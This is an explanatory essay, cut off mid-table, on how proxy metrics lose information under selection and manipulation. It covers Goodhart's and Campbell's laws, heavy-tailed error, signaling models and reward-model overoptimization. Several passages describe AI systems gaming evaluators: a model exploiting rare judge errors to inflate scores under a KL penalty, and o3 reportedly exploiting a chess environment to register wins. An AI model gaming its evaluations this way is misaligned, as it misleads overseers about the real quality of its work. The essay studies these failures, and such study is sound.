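# Proxy metrics under manipulation: when a measurement stops carrying information

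## What is a proxy metric, and what does it mean for one to be informative?

A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools use exam marks to estimate what pupils know, and in the 1970s central banks used growth in the money stock as a guide to future inflation. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it carries information about what it stands in for, and it can become less informative even if its definition stays the same. Goodhart's law, originally a remark by a British economist, links this loss to use, because a regularity that held while people only observed it tends to break down once someone relies on it for control.

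When a pupil takes a mathematics test at the end of a school year, the pupil's knowledge is the *target*, t, the quantity that someone cares about and cannot observe directly. The mark is the *proxy*, or *score*, x. Whoever reads the mark and acts on it, such as a university choosing whom to admit, is the *measurer*, and the pupil is the *measured party*. If a ministry ranks schools by their pupils' marks, the school is a measured party too. In other settings, the measured party may be a bank or an AI system. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, set up the problem in much the same way. Every possible state of the world s has a value G(s) to a regulator, who cannot act on G and instead uses a metric M(s). In their simplest case, the regulator accepts only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c, just as a university might accept only applicants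 with a minimum mark.

A gap between x and t exists before anyone tries to exploit it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two ordinary reasons. The measurer has to decide before the long-run outcome is known, and has limited resources, so a test can include only so many questions. A pupil who happened to revise the chapter that was tested does better than one who knows just as much but revised a different chapter. Test theorists call this gap measurement error, even when nobody has made a mistake.

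### Three measures of informativeness

The informativeness of a score is how much it reduces uncertainty about the target. There are several ways to put a number on that. The most familiar is the *correlation* of x and t, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when pupils with above-average marks also know more than average, in proportion:

r = Cov(x, t) / (SD(x) × SD(t))

Cov, the covariance, is the average product of the two quantities' distances from their own means, and SD is the standard deviation.

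*R²* is the share of the target's variance that the best straight-line prediction from the score accounts for:

R² = 1 − Var(t − t̂) / Var(t)

Here t̂ is the prediction. With a single score and a straight line, R² is just the correlation squared.

*Mutual information* is the average drop in uncertainty about t on learning x:

I(x; t) = H(t) − H(t | x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty usually expressed in bits. A yes-or-no question has one bit of entropy if both answers are equally likely.

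Suppose pupils' knowledge has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the test adds independent error with a standard deviation of 5. The variance of knowledge is then 100 and the variance of marks is 125. R² is 100/125, or 0.80, and the correlation between knowledge and marks is its square root, about 0.89. If knowledge and error are both normally distributed, the mutual information between knowledge and marks is −½ log₂(1 − R²), or about 1.16 bits.

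These measures can disagree. Suppose the teacher also records how long each pupil takes, and the strongest and weakest pupils both hand in early, the strongest because they have finished and the weakest because they have given up. If the two groups balance, the correlation between time and knowledge is zero, and so is R². But the time still gives the teacher some information, because a pupil who hands in early is unlikely to be average. Mutual information is therefore above zero, since it is zero only when x and t are independent. However, it takes much more data to estimate, and R² is usually easier to work with and interpret.

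All three formulas describe what a reader could learn from the marks if that reader knew the *current* relation between marks and knowledge. A university that still uses an old conversion table may estimate students' knowledge much less accurately than the R² suggests.

### The same test in a different population

Each of these figures describes how a score relates to a target in a particular distribution, meaning the mix of pupils and marks from which it was computed. The same test can therefore produce different figures in different schools. If a selective school gives the test, with the same error, and the standard deviation of its pupils' knowledge is half as large, at 5 points, R² falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and the mutual information from 1.16 bits to 0.5. The pupils differ less from one another, so chance accounts for a larger share of the differences in their marks.

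Researchers who study admissions tests run into this constantly, because they can never observe t and have to use a later outcome instead, such as university grades, which only admitted students have. In *Selection and academic success of medical students in Hamburg, Germany*, the outcome data cover 22.7% of the applicants, and the researchers had to estimate statistically what the correlation would have been among the rest. Many studies skip that step. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* traces complaints about this practice back to the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it let in. The resulting correlations are typically very low, and readers conclude that the test is close to useless when it may have selected applicants well.

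*A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* argues that, for standardized tests in general, selection can distort the correlation even when the admitted students cover the whole range of marks. A university might accept low scorers only if something else in their application is outstanding. The low scorers who get in then tend to do well because of their other strengths, so the test appears to predict nothing.

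*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data on which someone learned a relationship and the data on which they use it. The shift can change how often each score x occurs, what the target t tends to be given that score, or both.

Suppose a university admits everyone with an above-average mark in the original school. A mark of 80 still means what it meant before, so the relation of t to x is intact and only the distribution of x has changed (statisticians call this covariate shift). But R² among the admitted pupils drops to about 0.59. Suppose instead that every pupil in a later year knows ten points less, and the examiners scale the marks so that the usual share of pupils gets each grade. The distribution of x is the same, but its relation to t has changed. R² stays at 0.80, but anyone who reads the marks by last year's standard overrates every pupil by ten points. The selective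 school differs from the original school in both respects, because its marks are less spread out and an extra mark is evidence of half a point more knowledge instead of 0.8.

So a fall in informativeness and a change in what scores mean can each happen without the other. The older literature on metrics often conflates the two.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Charles Goodhart (1997) recalls that when he was an economist at the Bank of England, the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money was predictable. He helped to estimate an equation that linked the amount of money people hold to incomes and interest rates. In 1970 it looked quite stable, both for a narrow definition of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on lending, since interest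 rates alone could keep money under control if the equation held. The limits were abolished in 1971. Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the equation broke down within a couple of years of its publication.

Goodhart thinks a large part of the explanation is that banks had just become free to compete for deposits. They bid interest rates up so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. The M1 equation held up through the same period. Similar equations were also failing in other developed countries, and the worst failure almost always involved the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

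Goodhart based what he calls a "jocular footnote" on that pattern, writing it for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984), as the first to mention "Goodhart's Law". In the usual wording, a regularity observed in the data will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". When Goodhart recalled the law in 1997, he dropped the "tend to" and made a government the subject of the sentence.

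Later writers have read this as a statement about information. The economist John Kay, in *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation* (2012), takes Goodhart to mean that a measure adopted as a target "loses the information content" that made it seem relevant. Goodhart's evidence from the early 1970s does not quite show that. The equation failed, which shows that the relation had changed but not that £M3 had stopped being informative. £M3 surged and then slowed before inflation did the same, and most British commentators at the time concluded that broad money was the number to watch.

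The years after 1979 fit Kay's reading better. The government had by then made £M3 the centrepiece of its financial strategy. The "corset", a scheme to restrain the growth of interest-bearing deposits, had pushed banks to route business through channels that the deposit figures did not include. When the authorities removed it in the summer of 1980, economists at the Bank expected some of this business to return and forecast that £M3 would rise by a little over 2% for the month. £M3 rose by nearly 5%. National income did not surge similarly, either then or during the fast monetary growth of the next few years, and the government eventually retreated to using several targets at once.

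The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976, with social programmes in mind, that heavier use of a quantitative indicator for social decisions exposes it to more "corruption pressures". It also makes the indicator likelier to damage the very activity that it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant quote this statement alongside Goodhart's. Manheim writes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that Campbell noticed the problem first and that Goodhart came to it independently. Versions of Campbell's idea go back to 1969.

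Goodhart's remark lacks the second half of Campbell's, which is that the pressure also corrupts the process being measured. Campbell's example was the clearance rate, the proportion of crimes that a police department solves. Officers under pressure to raise it could leave a citizen's complaint unrecorded until they had solved the case, which corrupts the statistic. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed, and this corrupts both the statistic and the justice system. Campbell also thought that school tests may be valuable indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but that once the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching suffers too. He described his evidence as mostly anecdotal. He claimed that corruption increases the more an indicator is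 used, whereas Goodhart wrote of collapse.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Unlike the earlier versions, this one doesn't mention government policy or statistical regularities, so it applies to any measure, and it leaves no room for degrees. Strathern's illustration was more careful. She observed that the more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the worse that degree becomes at telling students apart. This is a claim about informativeness in the strict sense, because the amount a score varies limits how much information it can carry. If half of all graduates reach the upper second, knowing whether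 a given graduate did so gives at most one bit of information; if nine in ten reach it, the maximum falls to 0.47 bits. This can happen without any cheating, for example if teaching improves.

None of the three separated the ways a proxy can fail. Manheim and Garrabrant later counted four, only one of which requires a second party with goals of its own. That kind is the hardest to fit to the school examples above, where the mix of pupils or the scaling changed, but no pupil chose a mark based on how the measurer would use it. Campbell illustrated the difference with two sets of figures from Chicago. The city's vote counts had elaborate safeguards and its census had hardly any, yet people distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had made almost no use of the census figures until shortly before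 he wrote. This is one man's impression of one city, but it correctly locates the problem in what people stood to gain from the figures. The formulas for correlation, R² and mutual information contain no term for who produced the data or why, which leaves open what changes when the data come from someone with a stake in the score.

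## How does manipulation differ from other ways a proxy fails?

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of proxy failure, which Garrabrant had first listed on his own: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manipulation by a measured party is adversarial, but it often works by worsening one of the other three.

### The four kinds

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, so it affects every inexact measure. A university that admits the pupils with the highest marks gets pupils who know a lot, but also pupils who were lucky on the day, so the group knows less than its marks suggest.

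*Extremal* failure happens when very high scores come from conditions in which the usual relation between score and target no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its highest readings go with more damage than the pattern at lower speeds would suggest. Extremal failure can also happen when the relation is the same everywhere but the measurer has fitted too simple a formula to it, such as a straight line that fits ordinary values well but is badly wrong for extreme ones.

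*Causal* failure happens when the measurer intervenes instead of just choosing. If someone uses a good model of wind speeds to decide where to build many windmills, the windmills slow the wind and the model stops applying. Similarly, general test-taking skills are one reason the same pupils do well on two different tests. A teacher who trains pupils in those skills changes that shared cause, so the marks on the two tests will probably correlate less afterwards.

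*Adversarial* failure is the one that needs a second party.

The main difference is whether the data depend on the measurer's rule. In regressional and extremal failure, the measurer selects from a population that would be the same under any rule. In adversarial failure, the population reacts to the rule, so changing the cut-off changes the data. Causal failure is in between, because the data change but the measurer changed them. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the same act differently depending on whether the person who does it is also the one relying on the measure. If a teacher alters marks, the failure is causal when the teacher relies on them and adversarial when someone else uses them to judge the teacher.

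Whether people react to the scoring rule affects what the measurer can learn from past data. If they do not, old records show how noisy the score is and roughly what a stricter cut-off would do. If they do, the old records come from people who were responding to a different rule.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failures by whether the measurer has given the other party an incentive. They call the kind without an incentive *adversarial misalignment*, and they consider it the closest to Campbell's law. In their model, the score is x = t + e, where e is the error, and the other party has its own goal a and selects for the product a × e. Suppose a school wants a university to admit its donors' children, and can choose which pupils take the test. It enters the donors' children who test better than their knowledge warrants (a = 1, e above zero) and other children who test worse than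 theirs warrants (a = −1, e below zero). The university admits the pupils with the highest marks and gets a disproportionate number of donors' children, although every mark is genuine. If errors average zero, a × e is uncorrelated with a among all the pupils the school could have entered, so selecting for it helps the school only because the university will later favour pupils with positive errors.

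They call the failure a *cobra effect* when the measured party has an incentive to raise the score, after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. In a *normal* cobra effect, the measured party changes something that affects the score and that the measurer overlooked. For example, a school that is paid by results might obtain the questions in advance. In a *non-causal* cobra effect, the measured party only selects which results to report. Suppose the school has each pupil sit three equivalent tests and submits the best mark. If the error in each mark has a standard deviation of 5 points, the average submitted mark rises by about 4 points, although nobody has learned anything.

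*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) draws another distinction, for AI agents. In what it calls the Goodhart regime, the agent moves effort from things the evaluation doesn't cover to things it does. The evaluation works as well as before, and the measurer can improve matters by evaluating more things. In the Campbell regime, the agent also puts effort into producing outputs that are harder to assess, so the evaluation itself gets worse. The Campbell regime is so far a conjecture that has been only partially analyzed.

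### Selecting on noise

The simplest non-reactive case is useful as a baseline. Suppose the score is the target plus independent error, and both are normally distributed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected target for someone with a score of x:

E[t | x] = E[t] + (x − E[x]) × Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

If the target and the error have the same variance, the last factor is one half. Pupils who score 40 points above the mean are then, on average, only 20 points above the mean in knowledge.

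The table shows what happens as the university becomes more selective, if knowledge and error both have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Pupils admitted | Average mark, points above the mean | Average knowledge, points above the mean | Correlation of mark and knowledge among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 24.8 | 12.4 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 37.7 | 18.8 | 0.30 |
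| Top 0.1% | 47.6 | 23.8 | 0.25 |

Whatever the cut-off, the admitted pupils know less than their marks indicate, because half of their apparent advantage is luck. But a stricter cut-off always brings in pupils who know more on average, even though the correlation between marks and knowledge falls, as it did when the university admitted everyone with an above-average mark. A university with only this problem should still take the pupils with the highest marks and just lower its expectations of them.

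So if harder selection starts to produce worse results, either the error is not of this kind or one of the other three failures is occurring.

### When the error has heavy tails

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that much depends on the tail of the error's distribution.

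Suppose the target lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the error. The worst candidate needs an error of at least c to reach a cut-off of c, while the best needs at least c − 1. How much more likely does that one-point difference make the best candidate to reach the cut-off?

- If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the best candidate is about 7 times as likely as the worst to reach a cut-off of 2, and about 15,000 times as likely to reach a cut-off of 10.
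- If the error is exponential with the same standard deviation, the ratio is about 2.7 at both cut-offs.
- If the error follows a power law, with the chance of exceeding a value falling as that value to the power of 2.5, the ratio is 5.7 at a cut-off of 2, 1.3 at 10 and 1.03 at 100.

With exponential error, therefore, the selected group's average target rises at first and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *weak* Goodhart, because further selection is useless. With power-law error, the average rises and then falls until the selected group is no better than a random sample, which they call *strong* Goodhart because further selection does harm. While the average is falling, score and target are negatively correlated within the selected group. Candidates with a low target need a larger error to reach the cut-off, and a power-law error that exceeds some value tends to exceed it by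 an amount proportional to that value. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to worse candidates. The correlation can get as low as −0.5 even if the error is tiny compared with the target across the whole population.

The target's tail also matters. If it is heavier than the error's, and both follow power laws, the correlation between score and target among top scorers approaches 1, so the score works best in the range where the measurer uses it. Even when the error has the heavier tail, the harm can begin only under extreme selection. In one calculation with such an error and a power-law target, El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw strong Goodhart only when selecting about one candidate in four million.

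*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for broader classes of distributions. If the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the target's average among selected cases approaches the population average as the cut-off rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, this average rises without limit.

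As long as the error is independent of the target, a higher target value never reduces a candidate's chance of reaching the cut-off, so the selected group is on average at least as good as a random sample. The group can be worse than random only if the error depends on the target.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that target and error are independent. They found that when both are normal, dependence changes little, provided that the target varies more than the error. Among top scorers, the correlation between score and target still goes to zero while the average target keeps rising, which the paper calls *benign* Goodhart. If the error varies more and has a strong enough negative correlation with the target, high scores can go with low targets in the whole population, but then the score was never a usable proxy. The paper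 also redefines *weak* to mean that the average target among top scorers stays below the best possible value, and *strong* to mean that this average goes to the worst possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law case is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of "strong" in the new, stricter sense has a target that is never below zero and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large only where the target is small. A very high score therefore indicates a very low target. The selected average falls to zero faster if the error's tail is lighter, so a heavier tail is not always worse once the error depends on the target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang have an even worse case, in which the target has no lower limit and the selected average falls without limit. The error in that case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, and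 only the thickness of its tail differs. Someone who checked the score for bias and for constant accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Kwa and colleagues show that dependence can do damage without any heavy tails. Suppose that the target is normal with a standard deviation of 1, that people within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and that everyone else is measured perfectly. Of those who score above 5, people with a middling target outnumber people whose target really is above 5 by about 19,000 to one. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the selected average as 0. With these numbers it should be 1, but their point stands, since with independent error it would have been infinite.)

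### How a manipulator shapes the error

In all of these theorems, the error has a given distribution and the measurer then raises the cut-off. But a manipulator can choose the error, and a few manipulators are enough to produce the bad cases.

The original school test had an R² of 0.80, with standard deviations of 10 points for knowledge and 5 for error. If one pupil in a thousand, regardless of knowledge, buys the answers and gets a perfect mark, 50 points above average, R² falls only to 0.78. This hardly affects a university that admits the top 10%, since its students' average knowledge is 15.6 points above the mean instead of 15.7. At the top 1%, the figure is 21.7 instead of 23.8. But at the top 0.1%, it is almost exactly zero instead of 30, because nearly everyone admitted has bought the answers. Average knowledge rises and then collapses as selection tightens, as it does with power-law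 error, although a mark with a maximum has no heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues allow for this in AI systems by counting a bounded error as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over that range.

Manipulation can also produce the dependence that makes selection worse than chance. Weak pupils have more reason to buy the answers than pupils who would have been admitted anyway. If the buyers know 10 points less than average, the top 0.1% will also know about 10 points less than average, and the university would do better to hold a lottery. (Measured parties also differ in how far they can move their scores, which need not have anything to do with their targets.)

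Kwa and colleagues describe a similar strategy for an AI system. Developers often train a language model to score highly on an automatic judge, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. The penalty uses *KL divergence*, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. If the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, the model can very occasionally give an answer that gets an enormous score and otherwise behave as before. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high with almost no divergence, even though its answers are no better. In a toy version, the system can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the judge, and how severely. Kwa and colleagues expect, from an informal argument rather than a proof, that under a fixed limit on divergence the system will exploit the judge more severely and the quality of its ordinary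 answers will fall.

None of the theorems covers the reaction. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that they considered only settings without a malicious or adversarial player, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang list as an open question whether bad actors could add data that make the error's tail heavier. The example above fixed the share of buyers at one in a thousand, but it would probably depend on how many places there were and what a place was worth, so a university that tightened its cut-off might create more buyers. A calculation from last year's errors would then overestimate how far the university could tighten the cut-off before the collapse.

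Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error or tell in advance where further optimization will start to do harm. They consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and call for a limit on optimization. They seem right about what nobody can know, especially when a party can change its own error. But their conclusions go further than the theorems, which cover only particular families of distributions, and ignorance of the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. The observable scores provide some indirect evidence, because a light-tailed score would be unusual if the error in it were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two openly available judges gave to large samples of text were mostly consistent with light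 tails. As they acknowledge, this is little evidence of what a system would find if it searched for a judge's weaknesses.

### Over-optimizing a reward model

The best-known measurements of a proxy failing under optimization come from this kind of training. Developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then use it in place of the person, either to train a language model by reinforcement learning or to pick the best of n answers. Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to real quality as this optimization continues. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of answers, and could then track both the proxy score and the gold score.

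The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

best of n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best of n, the peak is at d = α / 2β. Gao and colleagues chose that formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so more optimization was possible before quality began to fall.

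They used the four kinds of failure to interpret the result. Selection on noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but under the simple model above it cannot explain why the gold score falls. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible explanation. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, and independent light-tailed error should not cause a fall, so they think the error probably depends on quality.

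Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the curves more precise in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew roughly with √(log M), which increases by only about 40% over that range. Log M fitted almost as well in several of their tests, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns are small. Their theory assumes that the candidates' true rewards are independent normal draws and that the labels contain only random errors.

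Gao and colleagues left adversarial failure out of their scaling laws because their models, from the GPT-3 generation, were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". That was a sensible reason in 2022. They advised caution in extrapolating the laws, since more capable systems might one day manipulate the proxy and the laws might then break down. Reasoning models have since shown some of this ability. Maier and colleagues cite a test in which models such as OpenAI's o3, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win.

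The general effect of capability on over-optimization is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that the language model's size had almost no effect, but they tried only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites experiments in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than weaker ones. It also cites a comparison in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

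Of the two methods Gao and colleagues used, picking the best of n answers is pure selection, because the model that writes the answers stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the model in response to its scores, so the population of answers does react, even if nothing in the model represents the judge or tries to fool it. Yet when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods gave fairly similar curves. So when quality falls as scores rise, the shape of the curve alone is not enough to tell whether the measured party has reacted.

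## When does manipulation destroy information, and when does it only inflate scores?

A score can stay perfectly informative even when many of the people it measures have manipulated it. The best-known example is the economist Michael Spence's model of hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers in the model cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how much education the applicant has chosen to get. Spence assumed, for the sake of the example, that education makes nobody more productive. Getting more of it is therefore pure manipulation, since it changes the score x but not the target t.

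### When a higher target makes a high score cheaper

Suppose every applicant has a productivity of either 1 or 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½, in money and effort combined. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least x* units and 1 to everyone else. Applicants then choose either x* units or none, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage.

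- A less productive applicant ends up with 2 − x* by getting the education and 1 by doing without, so does without if x* is above 1.
- A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − x*/2 by getting the education and 1 by doing without, so gets it if x* is below 2.

If the requirement is between 1 and 2 units of education, everyone who meets it has a productivity of 2 and everyone else has a productivity of 1. This confirms the employer's expectations, so the arrangement is stable. Education predicts productivity perfectly even though it does nothing to raise it.

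The same reasoning works with many levels of the target. If a weaker party finds a higher score worth achieving for its larger reward, a stronger party must as well, because the same increase is easier for the stronger party. A stronger party therefore never chooses a lower score than a weaker one. This reasoning relies on what economists call the *single-crossing condition*: on a graph of reward against score, a curve through the combinations that one party finds equally good crosses any such curve for a stronger or weaker party at most once. If scores can vary continuously, there is an equilibrium in which parties at each level of the target choose a different score, and a measurer who knows which level chooses which score can infer the target from the score.

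Spence called the condition necessary but not sufficient. Scores also need to come in fine enough steps. If applicants could get only one unit of education or three, one unit would not deter the less productive group, and three would cost the more productive group 1.5 for a gain of 1. The employer's expectations can also make the score uninformative. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the employer believes that anyone with fewer than x* units belongs to the less productive group, while those with x* units are an even mix of both. The wage is then 1.5 with the education and 1 without. If x* is below 0.5, everyone gets the education, nothing contradicts the employer's belief, and the requirement persists even though it conveys no information.

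Preserving the information can also be expensive. Raising the requirement from 1.1 units to 1.9 does not improve the sorting, but it costs each of the more productive applicants another 0.4. If the groups are of equal size, everyone would prefer to have no signal, in which case the employer would pay all applicants 1.5. The waste can be much larger when many candidates compete for one prize. Frankel and Kartik (2026) calculate in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* that such a winner-take-all contest among N candidates uses up (N − 1)/N of the surplus, which is half with two candidates and nine-tenths with ten.

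### Unequal gaming ability

Spence noted that random variation in the cost of education would prevent employers from telling applicants apart perfectly. Frankel and Kartik (2021) centred a model on such variation in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, building on a 1996 framework by Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel. Each measured party has a target t, which is also the score it would get if nothing depended on the score, and a *gaming ability* g. When a website's owner wants it to appear high in search results, t is the site's relevance and g is the owner's skill at search engine optimization, or willingness to do it.

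The measurer's decision, such as the site's ranking, rises in proportion to the score, with weight b. A party that moves its score from t to x therefore gets

b x − (x − t)² / (2 m g)

plus a constant. The second term is the cost of manipulation. It is quadratic, so moving a score twice as far costs four times as much. The cost is lower for parties with a higher g, and m stands for how manipulable the score is for everyone. One more point of score earns the party b and costs it (x − t)/(m g). The party keeps going until the two are equal, which gives

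x = t + m b g

Spence's condition still holds among parties with the same g, because the cost of another point, (x − t)/(m g), is lower for a party with a higher target. But it is also lower for a party with a higher gaming ability, so we can't tell from a single score which of the two produced it. If m and b are both 1, a site with a relevance of 2 and a gaming ability of 1 scores 3, and so does a site with a relevance of 1 and a gaming ability of 2. If the search engine halves the weight, the scores are 2.5 and 2, and the more relevant site is ahead.

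To see how much information the score loses overall, suppose that t and g are uncorrelated across the population. Then

Cov(x, t) = var(t)

Var(x) = var(t) + m²b² var(g)

Squaring the correlation then gives

R² = var(t) / (var(t) + m²b² var(g))

The average gaming ability does not appear in this formula. It affects only the average rise in scores, which is m b times the average g. The table shows both effects for m = 1, a target with a variance of 1 and an average gaming ability of 3.

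| Weight b | Average rise in scores | R² if var(g) = 1 | R² if var(g) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.2 | 1 |

In the last column, all parties have the same gaming ability and every score rises by the same amount. A measurer can correct for this by re-estimating the relation on new data. In the column before it, scores rise just as much on average, but re-estimating cannot restore the lost information. Frankel and Kartik write that search engine optimization and test preparation, their own examples, are a problem because some people do more of them than others, not because they exist.

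So score inflation is a poor guide to how much information is lost. On the school test, coaching that gives every pupil 20 extra points leaves R² at 0.80. If it gives 20 points to one pupil in ten, regardless of knowledge, the average mark rises by only 2 points, but R² falls to 0.62.

R² can also exaggerate the loss of information, because it measures only how well a straight line predicts the target. Suppose that honest marks run from 0 to 100 and that half the pupils, chosen at random, find a way to add 1,000 points. R² is then close to zero, but no information is lost, because anyone can identify the inflated marks and subtract 1,000 from them. Manipulation hides the target only where manipulated and honest scores overlap. If t and g are jointly normal, the scores overlap everywhere, so the honest scores cannot be recovered this way, and a higher weight makes the score less useful for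 every purpose.

### Ceilings and pass marks

Frankel and Kartik point out that even parties with equal gaming ability, who differ only in the target, can become indistinguishable if the score has a maximum. Suppose that full marks on the school test are 50 points above average and that there is no measurement error. If coaching adds 40 points to every mark, up to the maximum, the roughly 16% of pupils who know at least 10 points more than average all get full marks. R² falls only to 0.94, but a university that wants the top 10% has to choose among these pupils by lot.

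A pass mark has a similar effect further down the scale. In the model above, the reward rises steadily with the score, so every party has the same reason to gain another point. If pupils instead get one fixed reward for passing, only those who would narrowly fail will manipulate. Suppose each pupil is willing to manipulate their mark by up to 5 points to pass, and can control it exactly. Everyone who would have missed by 5 points or less then gets exactly the pass mark. No pupil ends up ranked above someone with a higher honest mark, but the measurer can no longer tell these pupils apart, or distinguish them from pupils who would have got the pass mark honestly.

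### Higher stakes and new audiences

The table held the weight b fixed, but readers who notice that a score has become less reliable will probably rely on it less, which reduces the incentive to manipulate it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows under fairly general assumptions that this adjustment does not restore the lost information. In its model, parties care about what readers believe about them, and readers take the parties' behavior into account. When the stakes rise or the score becomes easier to manipulate, the equilibrium score carries more information about gaming ability and less about the target.

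The linear model gives a sense of the size of the effect. If the variances are 1 and t and g are uncorrelated, the weight that best fits the data is equal to R². An equilibrium therefore needs

b = 1 / (1 + m²b²)

In this calculation m can stand for the stakes as well as for manipulability, because a party that values the decision twice as much behaves just like one that finds manipulation half as costly. With m = 1, the weight and R² both settle at about 0.68. They fall to 0.5 with m = 2 and to 0.2 with m = 10. If readers had kept the weight at 0.68 when m rose to 10, R² would have been only 0.02, so their caution limits the damage without preventing it. (A measurer who can commit to relying on the score even less than the data justify can do better still.)

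If t and g are uncorrelated and there is no measurement error, the rest of the variation in scores comes from differences in gaming ability, and the score explains 1 − R² of the variance in that ability. At m = 10, the score is a poor guide to the target but explains 80% of the variance in gaming ability. For example, an employer hiring search engine optimizers could learn a lot from search rankings.

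*Muddled Information* also shows that a score can become less informative to its existing readers when more people see it. Suppose that lenders use a credit score with a weight of 0.5, and that m and both variances are 1, so that R² is 0.8. Landlords then start to use the same score with the same weight. Borrowers now gain from both decisions by raising their score, so they respond as if the weight were 1. R² falls to 0.5 for the lenders too, and they would not find the cause by examining only their own use of the score, which has not changed.

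Making a metric harder to game can lead people to game it more. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, distinguish markets in which scores set prices, such as wages or credit terms, from those in which scores allocate a fixed number of places by rank. In the first kind, a partial improvement has this effect if most of the variation in the metric was gameable to begin with, because readers' trust in the metric rises faster than its exposure to gaming falls.

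Suppose a metric equals the target plus twice a gameable component, and the target and the component are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The best-fitting weight on the metric for estimating the target is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, so another unit of the gameable component raises the estimate by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the measurer redesigns the metric to count the component only once, the best-fitting weight rises to 0.5, and another unit raises the estimate by 0.5. The metric is now more informative, but the reward for gaming it is also larger. Gans and Kominers find that this never happens when places are allocated by rank. How much readers trust the metric doesn't change the order of the candidates, so a less gameable metric always means less gaming on average.

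### When the target and gaming ability are related

So far t and g have been uncorrelated, which is often unrealistic. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in university admissions, because a well-off family helps a pupil both to learn and to prepare for the test. They think a negative correlation is plausible on a shopping site, since sellers who pay for fake reviews may also skimp on product quality.

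Write ρ for the correlation between t and g. If m and both variances are 1, the formula becomes

R² = (1 + ρb)² / (1 + 2ρb + b²)

| Weight b | R² if ρ = 0.5 | R² if ρ = 0 | R² if ρ = −0.5 |
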